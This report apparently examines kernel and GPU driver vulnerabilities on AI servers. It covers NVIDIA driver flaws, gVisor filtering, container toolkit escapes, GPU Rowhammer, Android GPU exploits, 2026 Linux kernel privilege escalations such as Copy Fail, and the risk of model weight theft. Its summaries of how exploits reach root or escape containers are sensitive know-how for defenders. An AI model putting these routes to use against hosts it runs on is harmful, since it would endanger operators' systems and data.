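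That figure is the contributor's own, and it does not cover everything that NVIDIA's driver accepts. gVisor includes only commands that its developers have found a use for. The proposal also concerned two groups of control commands outside the 183, which gVisor forwarded to the driver without interpreting them. A program could send up to 1 MB of data this way that gVisor did not check. The proprietary modules also appear to accept some commands that are missing from the open source code.

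For the rest of Linux, Bommarito's June 2026 census found 586 entry-point functions for ioctl calls and decoded 1,289 commands. Of the 337 source files with such functions, 281 had no strict capability check. That is an upper limit on what unprivileged users can reach, because the analysis did not determine who has permission to open each device file. For instance, it counted a driver for test hardware as open, although in practice only root can use it.

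The census covers only drivers in the Linux source, so it omits NVIDIA's modules. It also undercounts the commands in GPU drivers it does cover, including AMD's, because they register their commands in tables that the analysis cannot read. When Bommarito tested the method on 22 known ioctl flaws, it found the vulnerable function in seven cases, but in none of the six that involved GPU drivers. The census is good evidence that many Linux drivers accept commands without requiring special privileges, but it is a poor guide to how many commands GPU drivers accept.

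### Why operators cannot remove most of it

Administrators commonly make a server safer by removing code it does not need. They can remove some of a GPU driver's code by leaving out the display modules, and they can withhold the GPU's device files from containers that do no GPU work. NVIDIA also protects certain administrative tasks separately, such as dividing one GPU into several isolated parts. According to NVIDIA's *Device Nodes and Capabilities*, user permissions and cgroups (groups of processes for which the kernel sets limits) control who may carry them out.

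The rest is harder to remove because the workload depends on it. A serving program has to allocate GPU memory, map it and submit work, and the code for these jobs is among the most complicated in the driver. An administrator can't block these commands without stopping the model, so an attacker who takes over the serving program can send them too. This is true even in a well-configured container without root, because the container needs the GPU.

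It is also hard to tell exactly which commands a workload needs, because the CUDA libraries are closed-source. NVIDIA may change the commands between releases, so gVisor keeps a separate list for each driver version it supports. The developers built these lists by running many GPU programs and recording the commands they sent. A program they didn't test may need commands that aren't on the list.

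In 2024, for example, a user reported in gVisor's *nvproxy* issue that a program had sent control command 0x3d05, which gVisor did not recognise. A developer ran the program without trouble on an A100 GPU in Google's cloud. The program could also get stuck without gVisor, so the missing command may not have caused the failure. An administrator who maintained a private list of permitted commands would have to investigate many such reports.

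Even a perfect list would have to allow the necessary commands. gVisor's documentation says that gVisor does not protect against driver flaws in the commands it passes through, and advises users to install driver updates promptly whether or not they use gVisor.

### Data from the GPU

The driver must also handle data from the card. After it sends a request to the GSP, it reads the reply and acts on it. The GPU also writes to other places in main memory that the driver reads, for example to report that a job has finished.

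Nova, a new driver for NVIDIA GPUs in the Linux source, is an example. Courtney (2026), in *[PATCH v2 7/9] gpu*, added a function that sends a control command to the GSP and waits for the reply. The function copies the reply's contents into kernel memory, checks a status code, and returns the contents as raw bytes, which the calling code has to interpret. If that code assumed a certain length or accepted an address without checking it, a malicious reply could corrupt the kernel's memory. Nova's developers write it in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, whereas NVIDIA's own modules are mostly in C.

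NVIDIA signs the GSP firmware, so an attacker cannot simply install a malicious version to send such replies. But the signature only shows that the file was genuine when the card loaded it. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the running firmware, or use the GPU to overwrite data that the driver trusts, as Lin and colleagues did. The driver therefore still has to check what comes back from the GPU, even if programs may send only certain commands.

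### AMD's driver and Google's TPUs

AMD's kernel driver is part of Linux, so other kernel developers review changes to it, and users get fixes with ordinary kernel updates unless they install a separate version from AMD. It also means that a driver flaw that lets unprivileged users take over the kernel falls within the kernel's threat model. NVIDIA said in 2022 that its code did not follow the kernel's design conventions and was not a candidate for inclusion in Linux.

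The exposure to unprivileged programs is much the same. Programs reach AMD's driver through /dev/kfd and a set of files whose names begin with /dev/dri/render. Some distributions let all users open these files, while others allow only members of a certain group. Tom's Hardware's *AMD VP uses AI to create Radeon Linux userland driver in Python* describes a small experimental program that Anush Elangovan, a vice-president at AMD, published in March 2026. The program opened these files directly, without AMD's usual libraries, and could allocate GPU memory, create queues and submit work. Elangovan wanted it for testing, but an attacker's program could use the same interface.

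Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), can work with less specialised kernel code. According to ibondarenko1, gVisor gives programs access to TPUs through VFIO, a general Linux framework that lets an ordinary program control a device within the IOMMU's limits. gVisor checks the parameters of every ioctl command it passes on for a TPU. With VFIO, much of the code that understands the device can run outside the kernel, where a flaw does not give an attacker kernel privileges. But the kernel still has to set up the IOMMU correctly, and VFIO has its own ioctl commands.

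## What have known flaws in GPU drivers allowed?

Researchers have used flaws in NVIDIA's Linux driver to take over the kernel from an ordinary program, from a cloud container and from code running on the GPU. On Android phones, attackers have used flaws in other companies' GPU drivers to install spyware. The record of phone attacks is longer, but phones differ from AI servers in ways that limit what one can infer about servers from these attacks.

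### Recent flaws in NVIDIA's driver

Quarkslab, a French security company, found two flaws in NVIDIA's open kernel modules in 2025. In the conference talk *CUDA de Grâce*, Palmiotti and Lovejoy (2025) presented another driver flaw that they had found at IBM. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced CVE-2026-24187, which it credits to Yegor Vasilenko. (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws.) The table also includes GPUBreach, the Rowhammer attack by Lin and colleagues.

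| Case | Class of flaw | What the attacker needs | Result | Test machine | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarkslab | Missing pointer check, then use-after-free | An ordinary process that can open the GPU's device files | Reading and writing kernel memory | Laptop with a T550 GPU | 113 days after the report |
| Palmiotti and Lovejoy | Race condition that frees memory twice | Code in a container with a GPU | Control of the host | A live Azure AI service | Dates not stated |
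| CVE-2026-24187 | Use-after-free | An ordinary account on the machine | Possible code execution and privilege escalation, according to NVIDIA | None described | Fixed drivers in May 2026 |
| GPUBreach | Memory errors on the GPU, then out-of-bounds access in the driver | Permission to run a CUDA program, with error correction off | Root on the host | RTX A6000 | NVIDIA said it might update its guidance |

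### Kernel control from an ordinary program

The first flaw Quarkslab found was in the nvidia-uvm module. On one kind of request, the driver followed a null pointer without checking it. A flaw like this usually only crashes the kernel's work on that request, but here the crash also interrupted the main nvidia module partway through an operation. This led to the second flaw, a use-after-free, in which the nvidia module kept a pointer to memory that the kernel then freed.

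Quarkslab exploited the two flaws together to read and write kernel memory from a process without special privileges. It demonstrated this access by making the process root. The exploit also overcame two Linux defences that place kernel data at unpredictable addresses.

The test machine was a ThinkPad laptop, but it ran Ubuntu's server package of the open modules, so the faulty code is not limited to laptops. The exploit would be harder to use on a server. It relied on the laptop's webcam driver, and few servers have a webcam. It also failed if other programs did certain things at the wrong moment, and Quarkslab expects it to fail most of the time on a machine under constant heavy load. AI servers are often busy, but an intruder might be able to wait for a quiet hour.

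Even a successful attack would be hard to hide, because the initial crash leaves parts of the driver locked and most new requests to it hang. Quarkslab thinks an attacker with control of the kernel could unlock the driver, but it did not test this. On an AI server, the model would probably stop responding and the operator would investigate. By then the attacker might have copied any weights still in the page cache.

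Quarkslab reported both flaws on 18 June 2025. NVIDIA replied in July that it could not reproduce them, so Quarkslab sent more details and a simpler demonstration. On 8 August NVIDIA said it would have fixes by mid-January 2026, about seven months after the report, and asked Quarkslab not to publish until then. Quarkslab refused because researchers normally allow 90 days, but offered to extend its deadline by 30 days, to 23 October. NVIDIA published the fixes on 9 October, probably about three months earlier than it would have without the deadline.

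NVIDIA's fix may be incomplete. NVIDIA added a safer way for the driver to store the record that had caused the use-after-free, but Quarkslab found it used in only one function. Other functions still use the old method, so a new flaw that makes one of them crash might leave the same kind of dangling pointer. Quarkslab did not test this.

Quarkslab and NVIDIA both identify the use-after-free as CVE-2025-23280, but their numbers for the other flaw conflict. Quarkslab's article lists it as CVE-2025-23300, while NVIDIA credits the company with CVE-2025-23330.

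### An escape from a cloud container

Palmiotti and Lovejoy's attack is closer to what an AI company that rents GPUs would face. They found a race condition that could make NVIDIA's driver free the same memory twice, which an attacker can exploit much like a use-after-free. According to an automated summary of the talk, they built a reliable exploit, used it to break out of a container on a live Azure AI service, and took control of the host machine.

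On this evidence, a driver flaw can be exploitable in a commercial cloud as well as on a researcher's laptop. According to the summary, the exploit makes attacks on other customers possible, but the summary does not mention the researchers reading another customer's data. Any effect on other customers would depend on whether Azure had put them on the same host.

NVIDIA credits Palmiotti and Lovejoy with three flaws: CVE-2025-23282, CVE-2025-23332 and CVE-2025-33219. Its list does not indicate which of them the talk was about.

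### How serious is CVE-2026-24187?

CVE-2026-24187 is a use-after-free in NVIDIA's Linux driver. The vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), covers GeForce cards, workstation cards and the Tesla line for data centres, as well as the software that divides a GPU between virtual machines. NVIDIA fixed it in versions 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01, one for each driver series it was maintaining.

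NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An attacker must already have access to the machine but needs only ordinary privileges. The attack is not complicated and requires no action from any other user, and the damage can extend beyond the driver.

Others rated it differently. OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, rated NVIDIA's driver flaws from that month as high. Ubuntu gave this one medium priority, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2026-24187*. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) rated all 15 flaws in NVIDIA's May bulletin as low.

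These ratings measure different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. A CVSS base score describes how severe a flaw is once an attacker meets its preconditions. Ubuntu's priority is its judgment of how urgently its developers should act. Cybersecurity Help probably gave a low rating because nobody can exploit these flaws over a network. That may be sensible for a desktop computer with one user. On a server that runs code from customers or an AI agent, an attacker already meets the main precondition, so NVIDIA's score is the better guide.

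When NVIDIA published the flaw, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no known exploitation. The agency judged that attackers could not easily automate an attack, but that a successful one could give them total control of the affected software. In October 2026 the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical forecast, put the chance of exploitation in the following 30 days at about 0.2%. Such forecasts are based on observed attacks, so they are probably less reliable for a skilled intruder who uses a flaw once, on one company's server.

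Some servers kept running vulnerable drivers after the fix was out. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company that looks after GPU servers for a financial customer listed the driver version on each server and asked whether it had to update at all. Of the 11 servers, three had a fixed version. Seven, including three with eight A100 GPUs each, had a version older than the fix for their series. The remaining server, with H100 GPUs, ran series 575, for which NVIDIA lists no separate fix. The servers had no connection to outside networks, so every update required a manual transfer and an approval process. Nobody has verified the list, and one customer's servers are too few to establish how common such delays are.

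### Counting NVIDIA's flaws

A yearly count of severe Linux driver flaws would show whether the problem is growing. NVIDIA's public list of acknowledgements cannot be used for this because it mixes driver flaws with those in NVIDIA's other software and does not give the product or severity of each flaw. A proper count would require going through the security bulletins one by one and separating the Linux flaws from the Windows ones.

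The acknowledgements suggest that more people are looking for flaws. The list that mainly covers flaws with 2023 numbers has about 20 entries, and the one that mainly covers 2026 numbers has about 100. More people looking would probably lead to more published flaws even if the driver's quality had stayed the same. A yearly count of severe flaws would have the same weakness.

### Attacks that start in GPU memory

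Lin and colleagues first used Rowhammer, rather than a mistake in the driver, to gain control of the GPU's memory. They then corrupted data in main memory, which made the driver read and write out of bounds in the kernel, even with the IOMMU on.

The whole attack took less than 20 seconds on an RTX A6000, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. The researchers reported the vulnerability to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid them $600.

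The attack does not directly apply to the GPUs that run the largest models. Nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on their high-bandwidth memory when the paper appeared. The attack also needed error correction to be off, and it is normally on in data-centre GPUs. Some operators of cards with GDDR memory, such as the A6000, switch it off because it can slow the card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory capacity. The researchers did not attack GPUs divided by NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which gives each customer a separate part of the hardware.

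None of these obstacles is certain to last. Researchers have caused Rowhammer errors in ordinary main memory despite error correction, and NVIDIA's Rowhammer notice lists Hopper and Blackwell, its recent data-centre generations, as possibly affected.

The driver wrongly trusts data from the GPU, whatever type of memory the GPU uses. The university reports that the team confirmed this flaw on other NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions. On a data-centre GPU, the obstacle is the first half of the attack, gaining control of what the GPU writes. An attacker who found another way to do that, for example through a flaw in the GPU's firmware, might be able to reach the kernel through the same driver flaw.

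### The record on Android

Evidence about real attackers is much better for Android, which also uses the Linux kernel, because Google's security teams investigate attacks on it. Since 2021, most exploits that attacked Android through a kernel driver have targeted the GPU driver, according to Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025). This comparison excludes attacks on the core of the kernel.

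Attackers target the GPU driver partly because apps can send it commands without special permissions. Android's sandbox keeps apps away from most of the kernel, but apps need the GPU. Previously, attackers often had to take over a more privileged process before they could attack the kernel. *The Doom of Device Drivers*, by Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues, explains that attacking the GPU driver lets them skip that step. Most Android phones also have either an Arm Mali or a Qualcomm Adreno GPU, so an attacker with one exploit for each can attack phones from many manufacturers.

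GitHub's *Pwning the all Google phone with a non-Google bug* (2023) reports that five of the seven Android zero-days that researchers caught attackers using in 2021 were in GPU drivers. For 2023, Maar and colleagues attribute four out of five device compromises to GPU drivers, while Metzger and colleagues attribute four out of nine privilege-escalation zero-days to them.

Both cite the same Google report, *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024), which counted nine Android zero-days in use in 2023. Five were privilege escalations, four of them in GPU drivers and one in the Linux kernel itself. Two more leaked information, and malware used the last two, which were in Android's application framework. "Four out of nine" is therefore correct only as a share of all Android zero-days, and the relevant figure for how attackers got control of the kernel is four out of five.

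Elsewhere in the report, Stone and colleagues count five GPU-driver zero-days for the year, two in Mali and three in Adreno. They do not explain why this count is different, but the fifth may be one of the two information leaks. With totals this small, adding or removing one flaw changes the percentages a great deal.

In one of these attacks, which Google discovered in December 2022, attackers used a series of exploits against Samsung phones. Jenkins (2023), of Google's Project Zero, analysed the last stage, in which the attackers combined a zero-day in the Mali driver with another in Linux's sound system. This let them read and write kernel memory at will, the same ability Quarkslab later demonstrated with NVIDIA's driver.

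Many of the attackers were professionals. Stone and colleagues attribute 13 of the 17 zero-days used against Google's products and Android devices in 2023 to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments. Such companies can fund months of work on an exploit.

Attackers also benefited from slow updates. Arm fixed one Mali flaw in January 2022, when attackers were already known to be using it. The flaw was still exploitable on some phones 11 months later, and Google's monthly Android security bulletin did not include it until June 2023, according to 9to5Google (2023). The delays extend beyond GPU drivers. Maar and colleagues examined 131 recent Android models and found that, in December 2024, 59.1% had at least one serious known flaw in a non-GPU driver that apps could reach.

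### How far phones predict servers

The attacks on phones are good evidence that capable attackers consider GPU drivers worth attacking. AI servers share the features that attract them. Unprivileged programs on these servers need the GPU driver, as apps do on phones. NVIDIA's large market share also means that one exploit may work against many companies, just as one may work on many phones because two makes of GPU are common. The type of mistake is similar too. Google (2024) reported that most exploitable GPU flaws are in the kernel modules, and Quarkslab found theirs there, as did Palmiotti and Lovejoy.

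The GPU driver probably accounts for fewer than four out of five kernel attacks on servers, even if it has the same number of flaws there. A phone app can reach very little of the kernel, so the GPU driver makes up a large part of what it can reach. A process in an ordinary server container can usually reach much more, including networking and file-system code, and an attacker who finds a flaw there does not need the GPU.

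NVIDIA's modules also use different code, so they do not contain the Mali and Adreno flaws, and the rate at which flaws are found in one company's driver does not show the rate in another's. Google and Arm have jointly examined the Mali driver and begun to block commands that ordinary apps do not need.

Driver updates can reach servers faster than phones. A fix for a phone's GPU driver goes from the chip company to the phone manufacturer and then to the owner, and a delay at any stage leaves the phone vulnerable. An operator of AI servers can install NVIDIA's updated driver as soon as it comes out. However, installing it interrupts the jobs on the server, and a long training run is a strong reason to wait.

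The biggest gap is in detection. The record of attacks on phones exists because Google employs people to look for them, and it is unclear whether anyone examines AI servers as systematically for kernel exploits. The phone record is evidence that a well-funded attacker with a foothold could obtain a working exploit for a GPU driver, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens on servers.

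### Flaws in the container toolkit

News about "NVIDIA flaws" in AI clouds often concerns the NVIDIA Container Toolkit rather than the GPU driver. The toolkit is a set of programs that run outside the kernel and prepare a container to use the GPU. They have to run as root on the host because they give the container access to the device files and the driver's libraries. A malicious container that can influence what they do may gain root on the host without any flaw in the kernel or the GPU driver.

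The security company Wiz found a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-23266, and described it in *NVIDIAScape*. The toolkit mishandled hooks, small programs that run while a container is being set up, so a malicious container could gain full root access to the host. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 on the CVSS scale. An attacker could exploit it without corrupting memory and would not face the difficulties with timing and system load that Quarkslab had.

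Wiz had already shown the consequences with an earlier toolkit flaw, CVE-2024-0132. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, reported using it to get into the systems of more than ten cloud providers. They described three of them in detail:

- At Azure Container Instances, they escaped the container but could not reach any other customer.
- At Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers, they could reach a limited amount of data, and the company detected them.
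- At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, they gained access to all customers' models, secrets and source code.

The same flaw had three very different results because the providers had built different barriers behind the container. Ben-Sasson and Riancho concluded that containers should not be the only barrier between customers and recommended virtual machines or tools such as gVisor.

The distinction between driver flaws and toolkit flaws matters to an operator mainly when choosing a remedy. Version 1.16.2 of the toolkit fixed CVE-2024-0132, which a new GPU driver would not have fixed. Moving the GPU driver out of the kernel would prevent the kind of attack that Quarkslab demonstrated, but not an escape through the toolkit. Either kind of flaw can still expose the weights, because an attacker with root on the host can usually read them.

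### Has anyone stolen weights through a GPU driver?

Lin and colleagues extracted a language model's weights in a laboratory, from their own model, before they attacked the kernel driver. The Paperspace case was closer to a real theft because the models belonged to customers, but the intruders were researchers who got in through the toolkit and reported the problem.

None of the researchers and companies behind the cases above reports a real theft of weights through a flaw in a GPU driver. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice, and an owner who does notice may prefer not to announce it. A less worrying explanation is that an intruder who can already read the weights by an easier route has no reason to use up a valuable kernel exploit.

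## How often are Linux kernel privilege-escalation flaws found?

An intruder without a working exploit for the GPU driver can try the rest of the kernel. The chance of success depends on how often usable flaws appear and how long each one remains exploitable on the server. Counts of Linux kernel flaws range from a handful to several thousand a year, depending on what they include.

### Thousands of CVEs

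The kernel project has assigned its own CVE numbers since February 2024. *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days*, an article by the IT services company noze, puts the total for 2024 at 4,325. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, listed 9,746 valid numbers since the project began. His tally has no row for bugs fixed in 2026, so it probably dates from around the end of 2025. Subtracting the 2024 figure gives an estimate of roughly 5,400 for 2025. For the first half of 2026 Kroah-Hartman counted 2,308, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing*, and 481 more followed by 23 July.

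These totals misleadingly make 2026 look slightly calmer than 2025, because in its first two years the project also gave CVE numbers to old bugs. Of the 9,746 CVEs in the tally, 4,256 are for bugs that developers had fixed before 2024. *Linux kernel CVEs hit a record pace in May* (Spengler, 2026) reports 177 kernel CVEs in March 2026, 378 in April and 892 in most of May, the highest count for any month without such old entries.

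Counting by kernel release avoids this problem. Releases 6.9 to 6.19 each fixed about 500 bugs with CVE numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Linux 7.0 fixed more than 1,000 and Linux 7.2 more than 1,500. Many of these bugs were years old. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman confirmed the figures count bugs fixed rather than bugs added.

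Most of these bugs are of no use to an attacker. The kernel's developers argue that almost any kernel bug might help someone compromise a machine, and they do not try to identify which ones would. They assign a CVE number to every fix for a bug that meets the CVE Program's broad definition of a vulnerability. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains that the definition covers any weakness affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a bug that can only crash the machine counts. In May 2026, one Debian kernel update fixed 399 numbered flaws, of which Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260513116* rated 1% high, 14% medium and 85% low.

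The publication dates also reflect the developers' schedules. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Schaumann (2026) pointed out that the project had published all 432 in less than a day and a half, on 19 and 20 July. Kroah-Hartman replied that the team had cleared a backlog from six weeks of conferences and holidays.

Sultan Alsawaf (2026), an engineer at the Linux distributor CIQ, had Anthropic's Claude models sort through all 481 CVEs from 1 to 23 July. The models discarded 214 after reading only their descriptions. They then read the code that fixed the rest, analysed the 63 most worrying flaws in depth, and tried to refute the findings that survived. This left nine serious flaws. Four could give an attacker root access or remote code execution, but only on particular systems, such as hosts that run untrusted virtual machines with AMD's SEV-SNP memory encryption. The other five needed a service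 or option that most machines do not use. Alsawaf concluded that none of the 481 was an emergency for servers in general.

The sorting cost about $192, and at least one result was questionable. It set aside CVE-2026-53359, a virtual machine escape nicknamed Januscape, because a fix already existed. But exploit code is public, and the fix does not protect machines that have not installed it.

### Working exploits and real attacks

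An operator has more reason to worry about flaws with a public, working exploit, since an intruder can use those without doing any research. The *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker*, maintained by UW–Madison's security staff, had nine entries for 2026 by 7 July, all with public exploit code. The Linux kernel project published about 250 times as many CVEs in the first half of the year as the tracker had entries.

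Nine is a minimum, because the staff list only the flaws they decided to follow. Researchers have exploited about 130 kernel flaws in Google's kernelCTF bounty programme over the years, and attackers may hold exploits that nobody else knows about.

The tracker marks two of the nine, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll, as used in real attacks. Other sources confirm attacks with Copy Fail. The tracker gives no details of attacks with Bad Epoll, and the finder's account of that flaw mentions none. A count of known attacks also misses intrusions that victims never noticed.

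### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a logic error in the code through which ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption functions. It dates from 2017, when developers made the code faster by letting it work on data in place. As a result, an unprivileged user could make the kernel overwrite four bytes in the page cache's copy of any file the user could read, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*. The file on disk did not change, but programs read the cached copy, so the user could exploit the altered copy to become root.

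Unlike many kernel exploits, Copy Fail doesn't depend on exact timing or on addresses that differ between kernel versions. Its finders report in Xint Code's *Copy Fail* that the same 732-byte script worked unchanged on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE. All the containers on a machine share one page cache, so an attacker could also use the flaw to escape from a container. The finders gave the highest priority to machines that run other people's code, including notebook services and sandboxes for AI agents.

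Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, found the flaw with Xint Code, the company's AI tool for analysing source code. The tool's scan of the kernel's cryptography code took about an hour and also found other serious bugs.

Lee told the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. According to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, the fix went into the main kernel source on 1 April, the flaw received its CVE number on 22 April, and Theori published it with a working exploit on 29 April. Some major distributions still had no update. On 1 May the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, Borecraft (2026) reports, and federal agencies had until 15 May to install the fix. Microsoft had by then seen early tests of the exploit.

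Some distributions did not ship the fix in the four weeks before the exploit appeared. In *so copyfail cve 2026 31431 is a thing*, Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst who posts as wdormann, blamed this partly on Theori appearing to have contacted only the kernel's developers, whereas finders usually warn the major distributions as well. He also blamed the volume of CVEs, since the one that might have alerted the distributions was among several hundred that month. Its severity score of 7.8 out of 10 did not make it stand out either, and Alsawaf cites the score as an example of how uninformative these scores are.

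The length of the patch gap depends on when the attacker learned of the flaw. If a server started running the fixed kernel on 6 May, an attacker who waited for the public exploit had one week to attack it. An attacker who studied changes to the kernel source and recognised the purpose of the 1 April fix had five weeks. An attacker who had found the flaw privately could have used it for up to nine years.

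### The other flaws of 2026

Dirty Frag became public in May. Like Copy Fail, it involved the page cache. UW–Madison lists it with a related flaw called Fragnesia.

Two more flaws followed in early July. GhostLock is a use-after-free in futexes, which programs use to coordinate their threads. According to Linux Journal's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, its finders could go from an ordinary account to root in about five seconds, succeeded 97% of the time, and could also escape from containers. Bad Epoll is a race condition in epoll, which lets a program wait for activity on many files or network connections at once. Jaeyoung Chung, a doctoral student at Seoul National University, wrote an exploit that succeeded 99% of the time on one of his two test kernels. Schaumann (2026) passed on Chung's account to a security mailing list in *CVE-2026-46242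 ("Bad Epoll") local privilege escalation on Linux, including Android*. In it, Chung warns that epoll can't be switched off, so the patch is the only remedy.

In October, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which collects reports of flaws from researchers, sent six of these reports to public mailing lists before fixes were ready. Root.cz's *Zero Day Initiative omylem zveřejnil nezáplatované chyby jádra v LKML* describes this as an apparent mistake. Five of the flaws were in the kernel and one was in ConnMan, a separate network manager. Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, considers ZDI-CAN-33367 the most urgent because it came with a working exploit. This flaw in the networking code lets an ordinary user alter the cached contents of files. The support company TuxCare used the exploit to become root on current versions of Debian and Ubuntu, among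 others.

Attackers can exploit three of the autumn's flaws without an account on the target machine. CVE-2026-98432 is a use-after-free in the code for TCP, the protocol behind most network connections. Anthropic researchers built an exploit for it that gave them root over the network on machines accepting Multipath TCP, an extension of TCP. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432* notes that programs written in recent versions of the Go language accept Multipath TCP by default, including many parts of Kubernetes, the usual software for managing containers. NFS2ROOT gives an attacker root over the network on file servers that use the kernel's NFS service, according to TechRadar's *Linux users beware*. CVE-2026-99312 lets an attacker with root in a virtual machine on some AMD servers reach the host's memory. Researchers read about 127 GB of it on a host at the cloud company DigitalOcean, according to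 TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*.

| Flaw | Public | Age | Finder | Fix | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | 29 April | 9 years | Researcher with an AI tool | In the kernel source 28 days earlier; some distributions had no update | Yes, by 1 May |
| Dirty Frag, Fragnesia | May | Not stated | Not stated | Rushed out after an embargo on Dirty Frag broke | None recorded |
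| GhostLock | Early July | 15 years | AI tool | Available at publication | None reported |
| Bad Epoll | Early July | 3 years | Doctoral student | 66 days after the first report, ten weeks before publication | One unconfirmed record |
| CVE-2026-98432 | 15 October | About 10 years | Anthropic researchers | In the kernel source ten days earlier | None reported |
| ZDI-CAN-33367 | 20–21 October | Not stated | Zero Day Initiative and another source | None in the kernel source when the exploit appeared | None by 24 October |
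| NFS2ROOT | November | 12 years | French government researcher and, separately, an AI system | Submitted in August | None by 27 November |
| CVE-2026-99312 | November | 4 years | Security company researcher | In stable kernels on 17 November | None outside research |

Even an operator who installs every update on the day it arrives can have a patch gap of weeks. Developers fixed the TCP flaw on 5 October, but *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported later that month that Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had no fixed kernels. Debian 12 and Ubuntu still lacked the fix for CVE-2026-99312 on 25 November, eight days after it reached the stable kernels, although Debian 13 had it. A server must also restart before a new kernel protects it.

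The remote flaws also complicate the earlier calculation, which multiplied the chance of a foothold by the chance of a later kernel compromise, because an attacker who can reach a vulnerable TCP port gets both at once. Keeping untrusted code off the server does not help against such a flaw, but a firewall may.

### Is the supply running out?

Kroah-Hartman sees the surge in fixes as progress. He told Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, that developers were "fixing lots of old debt" and not adding more buggy code than before. If he is right, AI tools are working through a limited number of old mistakes, and usable flaws should eventually become rare.

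BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, may already be close to that point. In November Linus Torvalds passed on a report from its maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, that fixes there were arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds thought this might be a sign of "the tide starting to turn", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, but he added that most other areas had not got that far. LinuxStans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* points out that the announcement contained no figures. It also suggests that BPF might be ahead because its developers have used AI to review changes for some time and so catch some bugs before they enter the kernel. Elsewhere, developers are deleting old drivers, along with any flaws in them.

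Duplicate reports are another sign that the number of flaws is limited. According to the kernel's new reporting rules, described in Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026), several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose two independent searches of the kernel each find 50 flaws. If 40 are the same, the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 40, or about 63, and most of the flaws are already known. If only five are the same, the estimate is 500.

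However, the searches are not independent. Many of the duplicates come from people running the same AI tools, which are likely to find and miss the same bugs. Heavy overlap therefore suggests that these tools can find only a limited number of flaws, but it gives little information about the flaws they can't find.

Anthropic's Mythos model missed Bad Epoll, one of two race conditions that a single change in April 2023 introduced into epoll, whose code is only about 2,500 lines long. Mythos found the other, CVE-2026-43074, which Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CM0TCREP* rates as highly severe. Chung, who reported Bad Epoll, suspects that Mythos had examined the area closely. He suggests that it may have missed the bug because the two operations have to collide within about six instructions, or because the bug usually does not set off the kernel's memory-error detector once the first one is fixed. This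 is only one case, but it shows that a strong model can miss flaws even in a small piece of code. Later models may find what Mythos missed, which would add to the number of known flaws before it reduced the number of unknown ones.

The ages in the table could also be used to argue that usable flaws are dense, but they mainly show that earlier searches were weak. Copy Fail survived nine years of human review and GhostLock fifteen, in code that nearly every Linux machine contains, but flaws can survive that long whether there are few of them or many. A trend in the ages would be more informative, because new discoveries should increasingly be of recent mistakes if the old flaws are running out. That had not happened by November, when one of the newly found flaws was twelve years old and another four. However, a handful of flaws that made the news is too small a sample to reveal a trend, and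 old flaws are more likely to make the news.

Comparing the number of bugs fixed with the number introduced would show whether the stock of bugs is shrinking, if both numbers were available. Suppose each release adds 500 bugs that would qualify for a CVE and fixes 1,500. The stock would then shrink by 1,000 per release. With about five releases a year, a stock of 5,000 would last one year and a stock of 50,000 would last ten. Nobody knows which stock size is closer to the real one. The number of bugs introduced is also uncertain for recent releases, because bugs often take years to find, so a new release appears to have fewer than it does.

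Some fixes leave a flaw behind. ZDI-CAN-33367 was in a path that the fix for Dirty Frag had missed, and CVE-2026-99312 came from an incomplete fix made in 2022. The first proposed patch for Bad Epoll was wrong too, and the discussion stalled until Chung reported the problem again two months later.

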